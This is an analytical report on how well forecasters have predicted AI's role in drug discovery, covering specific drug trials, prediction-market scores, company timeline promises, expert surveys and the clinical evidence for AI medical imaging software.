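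Promising Phase 2 results in lung fibrosis have not always been confirmed in Phase 3. Pamrevlumab, an antibody developed without AI, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 2 trial of 103 patients but failed in Phase 3 in 2023.

Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers, each treated for a year. If half of them get the drug, each group will be about nine times as large as in Phase 2a. That would cut the uncertainty about the drug's effect to roughly a third, provided patients' results vary as much as they did in Phase 2a. The longer treatment also matters because a gain seen at 12 weeks could fade. The trial's registry entry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

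### Zasocitinib and GB-0895

Zasocitinib has much stronger clinical evidence. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*. Takeda tested it against a placebo and apremilast, an older psoriasis pill, in two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. The table shows the 16-week results from Takeda (2026), with the smaller trial first.

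| Outcome | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4% and 69.2% | 32.1% and 29.7% | 10.7% and 12.6% |
| Complete clearance (PASI 100) | 33.4% and 25.2% | 2.9% and 4.3% | 0.7% and 1.1% |

Two large trials had nearly the same result, which leaves little doubt that zasocitinib works. By week 16, more patients on the drug than on placebo had reported an adverse event (62.1% versus 46.9%), and more had a serious one (3.0% versus under 1%). Takeda describes the drug as generally well tolerated.

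A third trial is more informative about what Nimbus's method contributed, because it compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, another pill that blocks TYK2. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. That is one more patient with clear skin for every four or five treated with zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, attributes the gap to zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and longer-lasting effect.

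Zasocitinib and deucravacitinib act on the same protein, so zasocitinib's advantage probably comes from the molecule or its dose. This supports the idea that computational methods can produce better molecules, but it is not evidence that they can find better targets, because Bristol Myers Squibb had already launched deucravacitinib for psoriasis in 2022. Machine learning's contribution is also unclear, because Nimbus might have found the same compound using the physics simulations without machine learning.

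The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review, a faster track for drugs that could be a significant improvement. Pharmaphorum expects a decision in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). If approved, zasocitinib would be the first new molecule widely described as AI-discovered to be approved in the US, though the company that discovered it objects to that description.

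GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from the American company Generate Biomedicines, also has a familiar target. It blocks TSLP, a protein that helps start inflammation in the airways, and an asthma drug already on the market does the same. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. Two Phase 3 trials began around the start of 2026, each with a planned 786 patients, and the main results are expected between late 2028 and early 2029, according to their registry entries. If GB-0895 works, its main advantage may be fewer injections, which would help patients but would be little evidence that AI can find new biology.

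### Drugs that companies stopped

Several of the field's early drugs have failed or stalled:

| Drug | Company | Condition | Last stage | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase 1 | Not for safety reasons |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | Phase 1/2 | Doubts about its effectiveness |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase 2a | No better than placebo |
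| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2 | Limited efficacy |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Acute myeloid leukemia | Phase 1 | Two deaths linked to the drug |

DSP-1181 became famous because its developers said they had found it in under a year, when this work usually takes four or five. It entered Phase 1 in January 2020. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that its developers stopped developing it after that trial even though its safety looked good. Its fast discovery therefore did not benefit patients. The definition of success matters here, because DSP-1181 could count as a Phase 1 success for passing its safety test or as a failure for never reaching Phase 2.

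Exscientia's other drug, EXS-21546, blocked the A2A receptor, which tumors can use to suppress the immune system. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, the company stopped the program after a competitor's data suggested the approach had limited effect. If A2A was a poor target, a better molecule for blocking it would have failed too.

BenevolentAI and Recursion got as far as testing efficacy. BenevolentAI used its software to choose targets for eczema and developed a cream that blocks them. In 2023 the cream failed to reduce itching or inflammation more than a placebo in a trial of 91 patients, and the company cut its workforce. Recursion photographed human cells with a disease gene switched off, then used image analysis to look for compounds that made them look healthy again. It found REC-994, a known compound, and tested it in 62 patients for a year. The drug appeared safe, and scans showed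 tentative evidence of smaller lesions at the highest dose, but patients felt no better. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the effect on lesions, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

In both cases the drug was safe enough to test but failed because of the underlying biology, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* would predict. SGR-2921 failed on safety instead. Schrödinger, which makes the physics software that Nimbus used to find zasocitinib, ended its leukemia program for the drug in August 2025 after two patients died in a Phase 1 trial and investigators judged that the drug had contributed. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should count SGR-2921 as a failure. Applying the AI label more loosely to drugs that work than to drugs that fail would inflate the success rate.

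### The approval in China

In late July 2026, China's drug regulator conditionally approved Mprosevir for adults with mild or moderate COVID-19, as 东方财富网's *国家药监局批准4款创新药上市* (2026) reported. Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug while it collects further evidence. Westlake University in Hangzhou developed the pill with an affiliated laboratory and company. The pill blocks 3CLpro, an enzyme the coronavirus needs to copy itself. Pfizer's Paxlovid already targeted the same enzyme.

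The team started with a DNA-encoded library, a mixture of 49 billion compounds, each carrying a strand of DNA as a barcode. They put the enzyme into the mixture, washed away everything that didn't stick to it, and read the barcodes of what remained. This left more than 100 candidates. Some would be false leads, such as compounds that stick to the wrong part of the enzyme or to almost any protein. Making and testing all of them would have taken a lot of work, so the team used an AI model to choose nine. According to Diario del Pueblo's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026), this took days. Six of the nine strongly blocked the enzyme, and one of them became Mprosevir.

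The team presents six active molecules out of nine as proof that the model could pick out good ones. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many of the other candidates would have worked, and the team did not test those, to save time. If a third of all the candidates were active, nine chosen at random would include six or more active ones only 4% of the time. If half were active, it would happen 25% of the time.

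The team then spent two years trying to improve the molecule, with AI models guiding each round of experiments, but concluded that the original was the best. AI therefore seems to have made the search cheaper without designing the drug. In an interview with 刘 (2026), *热点回应丨我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, Huang Jing, one of the project's leaders, said that AI was cutting the cost of drug research but had not yet transformed it, and that companies often used it for only one early step.

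The AI label also came late. On August 5, 高 and 刘 (2026) credited Mprosevir to the DNA-encoded library in *创历年新高，位居全国前列！杭州今年第5个1类创新药获批* and didn't mention AI. A month later, the university was promoting the drug as China's first approved AI-assisted drug. That description is fair, but a forecasting question about the first *AI-discovered* drug could resolve either way, depending on whether Mprosevir counts.

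There is little public evidence on how well the pill works. MedPath's *Mprosevir* lists a Phase 2 trial with 80 patients and a Phase 3 trial with 1,350, both against placebo. The August report calls the drug's efficacy "significant" but gives no figures, so readers can't compare it with Paxlovid's. Patients take the pill without ritonavir, the second drug in Paxlovid, which is a practical advantage because ritonavir interacts with many common medicines.

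### Time from project start to each stage

The announcements about Mprosevir emphasize that it took three and a half years from discovery to the end of trials. The table compares that with other stages and other drugs:

| Drug | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mprosevir | Team formed, March 2020 | End of Phase 3, September 2023 | 3.5 |
| Mprosevir | Team formed, March 2020 | Conditional approval, July 2026 | 6.3 |
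| Rentosertib | Search for a target, about 2019 | Start of Phase 1, 2021 | About 2 |
| Rentosertib | Search for a target, about 2019 | Phase 2a published, June 2025 | About 6 |
| Rentosertib | Search for a target, about 2019 | Start of Phase 3, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Zasocitinib | Compound identified, 2020 | First Phase 3 results, December 2025 | About 5 |
| Zasocitinib | Compound identified, 2020 | US decision due, March 2027 | About 7 |
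| REC-994 | Recursion founded, 2013 | Phase 2 results, 2024 | About 11 |

Zasocitinib's wait will be more than nine years, rather than seven, if counted from the start of the project. Nimbus already had a TYK2 program in 2017, when it signed a deal with the drug company Celgene over the program.

Mprosevir moved fastest, partly because of AI. 潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026) reports that the team took six months to get from a copy of the viral enzyme to the chosen molecule. But the trials were quick because of the disease. Patients took the pill for five days, and COVID-19 was common enough that the Phase 3 trial took ten weeks from its start to its main measurements, according to BiotechHunter's *Phase III Clinical Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of WPV01*. Approval came almost three years after the trial ended, a wait nearly as long as all the earlier work.

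Pfizer developed a drug against the same enzyme much faster than the Westlake team did. It began work on Paxlovid in 2020 and had US emergency authorization by December 2021. The comparison is unfair to Westlake because Pfizer started from a compound it had made after the 2003 SARS outbreak, while the Westlake team found a new type of molecule. Even so, an urgent need and a good starting compound saved more time than AI did.

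With rentosertib, Insilico went from searching for a target to a refined molecule in about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. The human trials have shown no such speedup. If the Phase 3 results arrive in October 2029 as planned, about eight years will have passed since Phase 1 began, with regulatory review still to come. McNamee and colleagues found a median of about eight years for trials and review together.

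## Forecasts about AI-discovered drugs and their record so far

Few forecasts about AI-discovered drugs have reached their deadlines, and most of those that have were too optimistic about timing. Traders on a play-money market gave an AI-designed drug a 30% chance of US approval during 2025, although no such drug was close to applying for it. The founder of Recursion predicted 100 drugs in ten years, and the company still has none on the market. In mathematics, by contrast, a forecast was too pessimistic. In 2025 a panel of experts gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve one of the field's most famous problems by 2027, and it did so in 2026. The evidence that forecasters underestimate discovery and overestimate its translation into practice is weak, because it comes from a handful of questions, one of which had the opposite result.

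### Two markets on 2025

The simplest forecast to score comes from Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* The market required software to have done a significant part of the drug's design and excluded repurposed drugs. The FDA approved no such drug in 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) still counted none in October 2026.

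The table gives the Brier score of the market price at three dates. For comparison, the last column gives the score of a forecaster who looked only at how far the drugs had progressed and forecast 2% throughout.

| Date | Market price | Brier score | Score for a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 30% | 0.090 | 0.0004 |
| July 2025 | 14% | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 9% | 0.008 | 0.0004 |

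All three prices scored better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would have scored, but the question was easy. In January 2025 the leading candidate for US approval was zasocitinib, which had no Phase 3 results until December. Takeda had nothing to submit for most of the year, and the FDA needs months to review an application. The remaining 2% allows for the possibility that the maker of an approved drug would announce late that AI had designed it. Choosing 2% is easier with hindsight, but a more cautious 5% would have scored 0.0025, still far better than the market in January.

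The cost of tying up money for a year explains only a few cents of the January price. Thin trading probably explains more, since only 28 people had traded by January and 36 by December. Traders were also unsure what counted as AI-designed. One Manifold user asked about this, and guessed that researchers would take the credit even if an algorithm had designed the drug entirely.

That uncertainty decided a second market. In Manifold's *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass*, 81 traders bet on whether a drug that owed much to AI that predicts or designs proteins would get through Phase 1 before 2026. The price was 20% in both January and May, then rose to 68% by mid-December. On December 15 the market's creator resolved it as YES because of GB-0895, Generate's asthma antibody. The company had reported good Phase 1 results in September and was going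 straight to Phase 3.

The rules, however, required the last day of the trial to fall in 2025, and one trader pointed out that the Phase 1 trial was due to run until May 2027. According to Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model the creator had consulted, every criterion was met except that the drug had not technically "passed" Phase 1. The creator judged that criterion to be at least 90% satisfied. Another trader had asked GPT-5 Pro and got an estimate of 8%.

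The market's creator resolved it YES, which gives January's price of 20% a Brier score of 0.64, which is terrible. Read literally, the rules required a NO because the trial was still running, and the score would then be 0.04, which is very good. Averaged with the approval market, the January prices score 0.37 under the creator's ruling and 0.07 under the literal reading.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

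Other platforms add little to the record of scored forecasts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* (2025) asked in early 2025 whether the FDA would let a company start human trials of a new drug on computer evidence alone by the end of 2035. The agency currently expects experiments on cells, tissues or animals. The final crowd forecast was 9%, but RAND had decided from the start not to score the question.

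Traders on Manifold have made far bolder forecasts. They gave a 27% chance that regulators would approve a drug without any human trials by 2034, which seems at least as drastic a step. They also gave a 55% chance that the FDA would approve an AI-developed cure for a previously incurable major illness before 2030. None of the three most advanced drugs in the US and Chinese pipelines easily meets those conditions. Zasocitinib and GB-0895 treat psoriasis and asthma, respectively, without curing them, and rentosertib's Phase 3 results aren't due until October 2029.

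The drug company Roche posted a question with a much nearer deadline on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. Good Judgment Open's *Between 9 February 2026 and 29 May 2026, how many of the* (2026) covered four companies: Absci, Insilico, Isomorphic Labs and Recursion. Forecasters predicted how many would announce a first application to test a new drug in people. Within about a day of the question opening, the crowd gave 35% to none, 50% to one and 15% to two or more. Forecasts this early wouldn't be a fair measure of the crowd's skill. Regulators keep these applications confidential and the question counted only announcements, so a company could file on time and still not count.

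One resolved Metaculus question about reaching clinical trials, *Clinical trials of a "universal" snakebite antidote?* (2016), did not involve AI. It resolved as No, and the community prediction from 72 forecasters was 43%. That gives a Brier score of 0.18, a little better than a constant 50% forecast. On Metaculus's own measure, which covers the forecast over the question's whole life, the community did slightly worse than a constant 50%.

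### Company promises

Companies forecast their own progress whenever they tell investors when a drug will enter trials. These forecasts rarely include probabilities, so most can't be given a Brier score, but some include dates.

| Company | What it forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | 100 drugs | Ten years | No approved drug after 13 years |
| Isomorphic Labs | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed |
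| Isomorphic Labs | First clinical trials | End of 2026 | Still preparing on November 17 |
| Insilico | Pivotal trials of rentosertib | None given | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |

Recursion's co-founder Chris Gibson often made the 100-drug prediction in the company's early days, according to Fortune (2025). He told staff that an 80% failure rate in trials would make the company twice as good as the industry. At that 20% success rate, 100 approvals would require 500 drugs in trials, far more than the roughly eight Recursion had in spring 2025.

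The dates were just as unrealistic. Recursion says it was founded in November 2013 and first received permission to start a trial in July 2018, for a molecule it had licensed from elsewhere. Even if it had put 100 drugs into trials that month and all had succeeded, the usual eight years of trials and review would have lasted until 2026. Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down* reports that Gibson later called the promise a "maximalist bet" that was wrong "not in direction, but in timeline", although the timeline was the part that anyone could check.

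Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, founded the Google-backed company Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's technology into drugs. In 2025 he said that it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that by May he had told Bloomberg he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical studies, which the company had begun. Counting the original forecast as correct on that basis would mean changing the predicted event after the deadline.

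On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and said the money would help drive its first programs "towards clinical trials". With six weeks left in the year, that wording suggests the company will probably miss the second deadline too. The delay is in the laboratory stage, so slow trials and regulators didn't cause it.

Insilico planned to take rentosertib into pivotal trials, the ones meant to support approval, but gave no date. PharmaVoice reported the plan after the Phase 2a results of November 2024, and the Phase 3 trial began less than two years later. Because the plan had no date, it can't be used to judge how well Insilico predicts timing.

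The results these companies can show are in speed before human trials. Najat Khan, Recursion's current chief executive, told Fierce Biotech that the company took 18 months to get its cancer drug REC-1245 from an idea about the target to the last studies needed before human testing. Khan also said Recursion makes about 330 compounds for each one that reaches the clinic, compared with 2,500 to nearly 5,000 across the industry. These are the company's own figures. They describe savings in chemistry, and a forecaster shouldn't assume equal savings in the years of trials that follow.

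Announcing early dates helps companies raise money, but people can be optimistic about their own projects without a financial motive. The trial investigators whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed were also far too optimistic about finishing on time. It therefore makes sense to treat a company's date for the kidney drug as close to the earliest possible one.

### How many approvals by 2030

Another open market shows how much the definition of an AI-discovered drug matters to a forecast. Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* counts approvals up to December 31, 2030. A drug qualifies only if AI helped to generate its final molecular structure. Finding the target is not enough. In July 2025, its seven traders gave these chances:

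| Approvals by the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| 1 to 5 | 47% |
| 6 to 10 | 12% |
| 11 to 100 | 15% |
| More than 100 | 5% |

The market's expected number of approvals is 16, but nearly half of that comes from the 5% probability of more than 100. The count presented in 2026 included only 117 AI-discovered drugs, so almost all of them would have to succeed within four years to pass 100 approvals. Seven people were trading with play money, so the 5% may only mean that nobody bothered to bet against it.

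The 21% chance of no approvals is more reasonable. By BIO's rates, a drug under review has a 91% chance of approval and one entering Phase 3 has 52%. If both zasocitinib and GB-0895 count as AI-discovered, and GB-0895's trials and review finish in time, the chance that neither wins approval is 0.09 × 0.48, or 4%. If zasocitinib doesn't count, because it was discovered mostly through physics simulations, the chance rises to 48%. Someone who thought zasocitinib had about a 60% chance of counting would forecast 21%. That forecast would depend as much on how zasocitinib is classified as on whether the drugs are approved.

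### What experts expect by 2040

The largest set of open forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

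For *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science in August and September 2025. One question was what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. The median expert forecast was 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for 2027 and 2030, but their median forecasts for 2040 were 45% and 15%, respectively.

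When LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually expect more progress, but drug discovery is one of the few exceptions. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to account for most of these sales in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

Those with high forecasts argued that by 2040 AI would be a standard tool, so most new drugs would involve it. Some pointed to AI-discovered drugs' high success rate in Phase 1 and to faster rounds of designing and testing molecules. Others noted that a few drugs earn much of the industry's revenue, so one or two AI-discovered blockbusters could take a large share. A few expected looser regulation or emergency authorizations in a crisis.

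Forecasters with low estimates replied that approval takes about a decade and that the advantage seen in Phase 1 had disappeared in Phase 2. Some expected drug companies to be slow to change their methods, and others thought AI might mostly produce drugs for rare diseases, which would add little to total sales. Disruption at the FDA also made some of them more pessimistic about the near term.

The two sides disagreed partly because they interpreted the question differently. It covered drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. Forecasters with high estimates mostly read this broadly, while some with low estimates wondered whether older statistical methods would count. If the question means methods that first appeared after 2022, zasocitinib does not qualify, because Nimbus identified it in 2020. A drug found in 2023 would then have to pass trials and review unusually fast to be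 on sale by 2030, and even an estimate of 5% looks high. On the broad reading, zasocitinib alone could provide some sales in 2027.

By 2040 the "AI-discovered" label matters less, because drugs discovered with AI will have had time to reach the market. Most drugs that reach the market in the late 2030s will have entered trials around 2030, so the forecast depends on how many companies use AI now and in the next few years, and on whether their drugs succeed more often. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis that put an AI-designed drug's overall chance of reaching the market at 9–18%, compared with the usual 5–10%. The analysis assumed that Phase 3 success rates would stay the same, so the whole gain came from early trials.

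Suppose AI does double a drug's chance of approval, and sales are proportional to approvals. If a fraction *f* of the drugs entering trials are AI-discovered, their share of sales is 2*f* / (1 + *f*). The superforecasters' 45% then requires 29% of new drugs in trials to be AI-discovered, and the experts' 25% requires only 14%. If AI makes no difference to success, the required fractions are 45% and 25%. None of these fractions looks implausibly high for a tool that much of the industry is adopting, which favors the superforecasters.

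A high share of sales would not necessarily mean more medicines. If every company used AI but the rate of drug approvals stayed the same, AI-discovered drugs could account for all sales without benefiting any more patients.

### Deaths and life expectancy

LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, asked about health itself. Forecasters gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these median expert forecasts:

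| | 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | About 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

Deaths fall by about 1.5% a year in the slow case and by almost 6% in the rapid case. Superforecasters and the public expected smaller differences between the two. Many forecasters doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because they blamed the high death tolls on poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI might instead save lives by making poor countries richer.

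Americans gained about 13 years of life expectancy in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. The forecast for rapid AI progress adds 16 years over the next 77, only slightly faster than before. The forecast for slow AI progress adds six, less than half the earlier pace. So the median expert seems to think that gains in longevity will slow down unless AI progresses rapidly, in which case they will roughly continue. Many respondents also expected richer Americans to get more of the benefit.

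At most one of the two scenarios will happen, so nobody will be able to score both columns of forecasts. The ten-year gap between the forecasts also isn't purely an estimate of AI's effect on health, because a world with rapid AI progress might differ in other ways, such as how much it spends on research.

### A forecast of mathematical discovery

The experts who forecast drug sales in 2025 also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the time of the forecast. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

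On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found by working with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

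If the Riemann proof counts, the 10% forecast scores 0.81. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so it is hard to deny that AI substantially helped. But many people with low forecasts had relied on the gap between a discovery and its official approval, which exists in mathematics too. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, and it took more than seven for the one problem already solved. If the forecast were about the award instead of the proof, the answer for 2027 would be no and the same 10% would score 0.01.

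The 10% was close to the historical base rate of one solution in 25 years, which is 4% a year, or about 9% from the survey to the end of 2027. Past timing gave a poor forecast in mathematics but would have given an excellent one for AI-designed drugs. The likely reason is that much of the slow work in mathematics was finding the argument, which AI could do, and computers could check the result within a day. For drugs, much of the slow part is waiting to see what happens to patients. Each patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial receives treatment for a year, regardless of how quickly Insilico designed the molecule.

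Some respondents had expected the change. They cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and Hassabis's statement in January 2025 that DeepMind and its partners were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, within a year to 18 months. Others thought the Millennium problems needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond current AI. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them.

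Hassabis's forecast about mathematics was almost right on timing, although OpenAI reached the result first, about 20 months after his statement. His date for clinical trials at Isomorphic has already slipped by at least ten months. This contrast is based on only two forecasts, both about work at his own company.

### Whether the errors run in opposite directions

The three forecasts that have outcomes provide a rough test of the idea that forecasters underrate discovery and overrate translation. The table compares the possibility that the stated probabilities were right with the possibility that discoveries happen more often than forecasters expect and translation happens less often. The figures in the last column are invented.

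| What happened | Stated forecast of the event | Chance of the outcome if forecasts were right | Chance if they err in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped solve a Millennium problem | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| No AI-designed drug won US approval in 2025 | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| A drug passed Phase 1, by the creator's ruling | 20% | 20% | 6% |

Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would assign an 84% probability to opposite errors after the first two outcomes. Most of the change comes from the mathematics outcome, because the missing approval was likely either way. Adding the Phase 1 market lowers the figure to 61%, because a drug made more progress there than traders expected. If the market's creator had read the word "complete" in the rules literally and resolved the market as NO, the figure would be 86%, which is 25 percentage points higher.

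These forecasts also came from different people. LEAP's experts made the mathematical forecast, Manifold's traders made the other two, and the company promises came from executives with a commercial interest. A real test would need the same people to forecast many discoveries and many clinical results. LEAP could eventually provide that test, but its drug forecasts haven't resolved, and its members change their minds. By its eighth wave, before the Riemann proof, the superforecasters' most common description of AI had risen from the technology of the decade to the technology of the century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

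Even a large set of forecasting questions takes years to produce a record. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Questions about Phase 2 results would resolve sooner than questions about approvals or sales in 2040. About 60 AI-discovered drugs have come through Phase 1, which is enough to build a useful record if someone writes the questions before the results come in.

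## AI medical software and AI-designed materials

A program that reads medical scans can go on sale without the years of human trials that a drug needs, and a new battery material needs none. These two fields help show how much of the delay in putting discoveries to use comes from trials and how much from other causes.

AI medical software has moved faster than drugs. The FDA typically clears an AI device within months, and by 2025 more than half of US hospitals used AI to help interpret images. But few makers have shown that their devices benefit patients, and insurers rarely pay for them separately. AI-designed materials have made less progress. In 2023 an AI system predicted 380,000 stable crystals, and its developer says that chemists have made hundreds of them.

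### From stored scans to clearance

Suppose one company builds a program that spots scarring on kidney scans, and another develops a kidney drug whose trial must follow each patient for two years. The first company can test its program in an afternoon on old scans with known diagnoses, but that test doesn't show whether the program works on another hospital's scanners or whether doctors make better decisions with it.

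To sell the program in the US, the company would probably use a route called 510(k), which requires it to show that the program is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 96% came through 510(k) and 76% were in radiology. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. The list covers only about 1,195 distinct products, because the FDA authorized several versions of some. A quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in.

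The median time to clearance for AI devices cleared in 2025 was 142 days, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Drugs typically spend eight years in trials and review. Devices avoid most of that time, mainly because their makers seldom have to run trials first. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, checked the public summaries for 717 radiology devices. Makers had done clinical testing for 29% of them, tested 8% with a person using the device, and tested 5% prospectively, meaning on new cases instead of stored ones. Only six devices had all three kinds of test. The summaries may omit some testing, but clearance is much weaker evidence of benefit than a drug approval.

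A program with no equivalent on the market needs a different route, De Novo, which creates a new category of device. The FDA had granted only 40 De Novo requests for AI devices, but 22 of the new categories led to 181 later 510(k) clearances. Anyone forecasting when the kidney program will reach the market should therefore first check whether a similar device already exists.

### A randomized trial of breast screening

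The Swedish MASAI trial shows how long it can take to test software on patients. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as in standard screening. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the readers find suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if it raised this rate by less than 20%. The table includes group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With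 AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI passed narrowly. The range also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. ICT Health's headline, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), therefore overstates the result.

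AI helped radiologists find more cancers during screening. They found about 340 with AI and 260 without it, calculated from the published rates. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 80 extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have helped the women, while others might never have caused harm. Learning whether AI-supported screening saves lives would take longer follow-up.

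The clearest gain was in radiologists' reading workload, which fell 44% in an earlier analysis of the trial, according to ICT Health. The interval cancer results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined. Casgevy, the CRISPR treatment, took about as long to get from its first patient to approval. So if buyers wait for this kind of evidence, medical software can take as long to reach practice as a fast drug.

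### Who uses the software, and who pays

In 2025, 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that about 30% of US radiologists used AI in their routine work that year. The share of hospitals is higher because a hospital counts even if only one department uses one program. An earlier survey, in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), found that 44% of 491 hospital leaders, radiologists and other staff were using AI imaging tools in 2022.

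If wide use means use in 50% of hospitals, AI image reading took about nine years to reach it, counting from 2016, when annual authorizations began to climb. It took 27 years counting from 1998, when the FDA cleared the first radiology device on its AI list. But this threshold is easier to reach than the one in Balas and Boren's study, which was half of the relevant patients.

Insurance claims suggest that AI software reaches a much smaller share of patients than of hospitals. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined about 16 million insured US adults from 2018 to 2023. Insurers paid separately for AI software in the care of 8,272 of them, or about one in 1,900. Three-quarters of the 14,133 uses were of one type of heart test. These figures exclude AI that hospitals paid for themselves or that came built into a scanner, so they measure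 payment better than use. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, reports that Medicare also has no general payment for AI used in colonoscopy, so hospitals usually absorb the cost.

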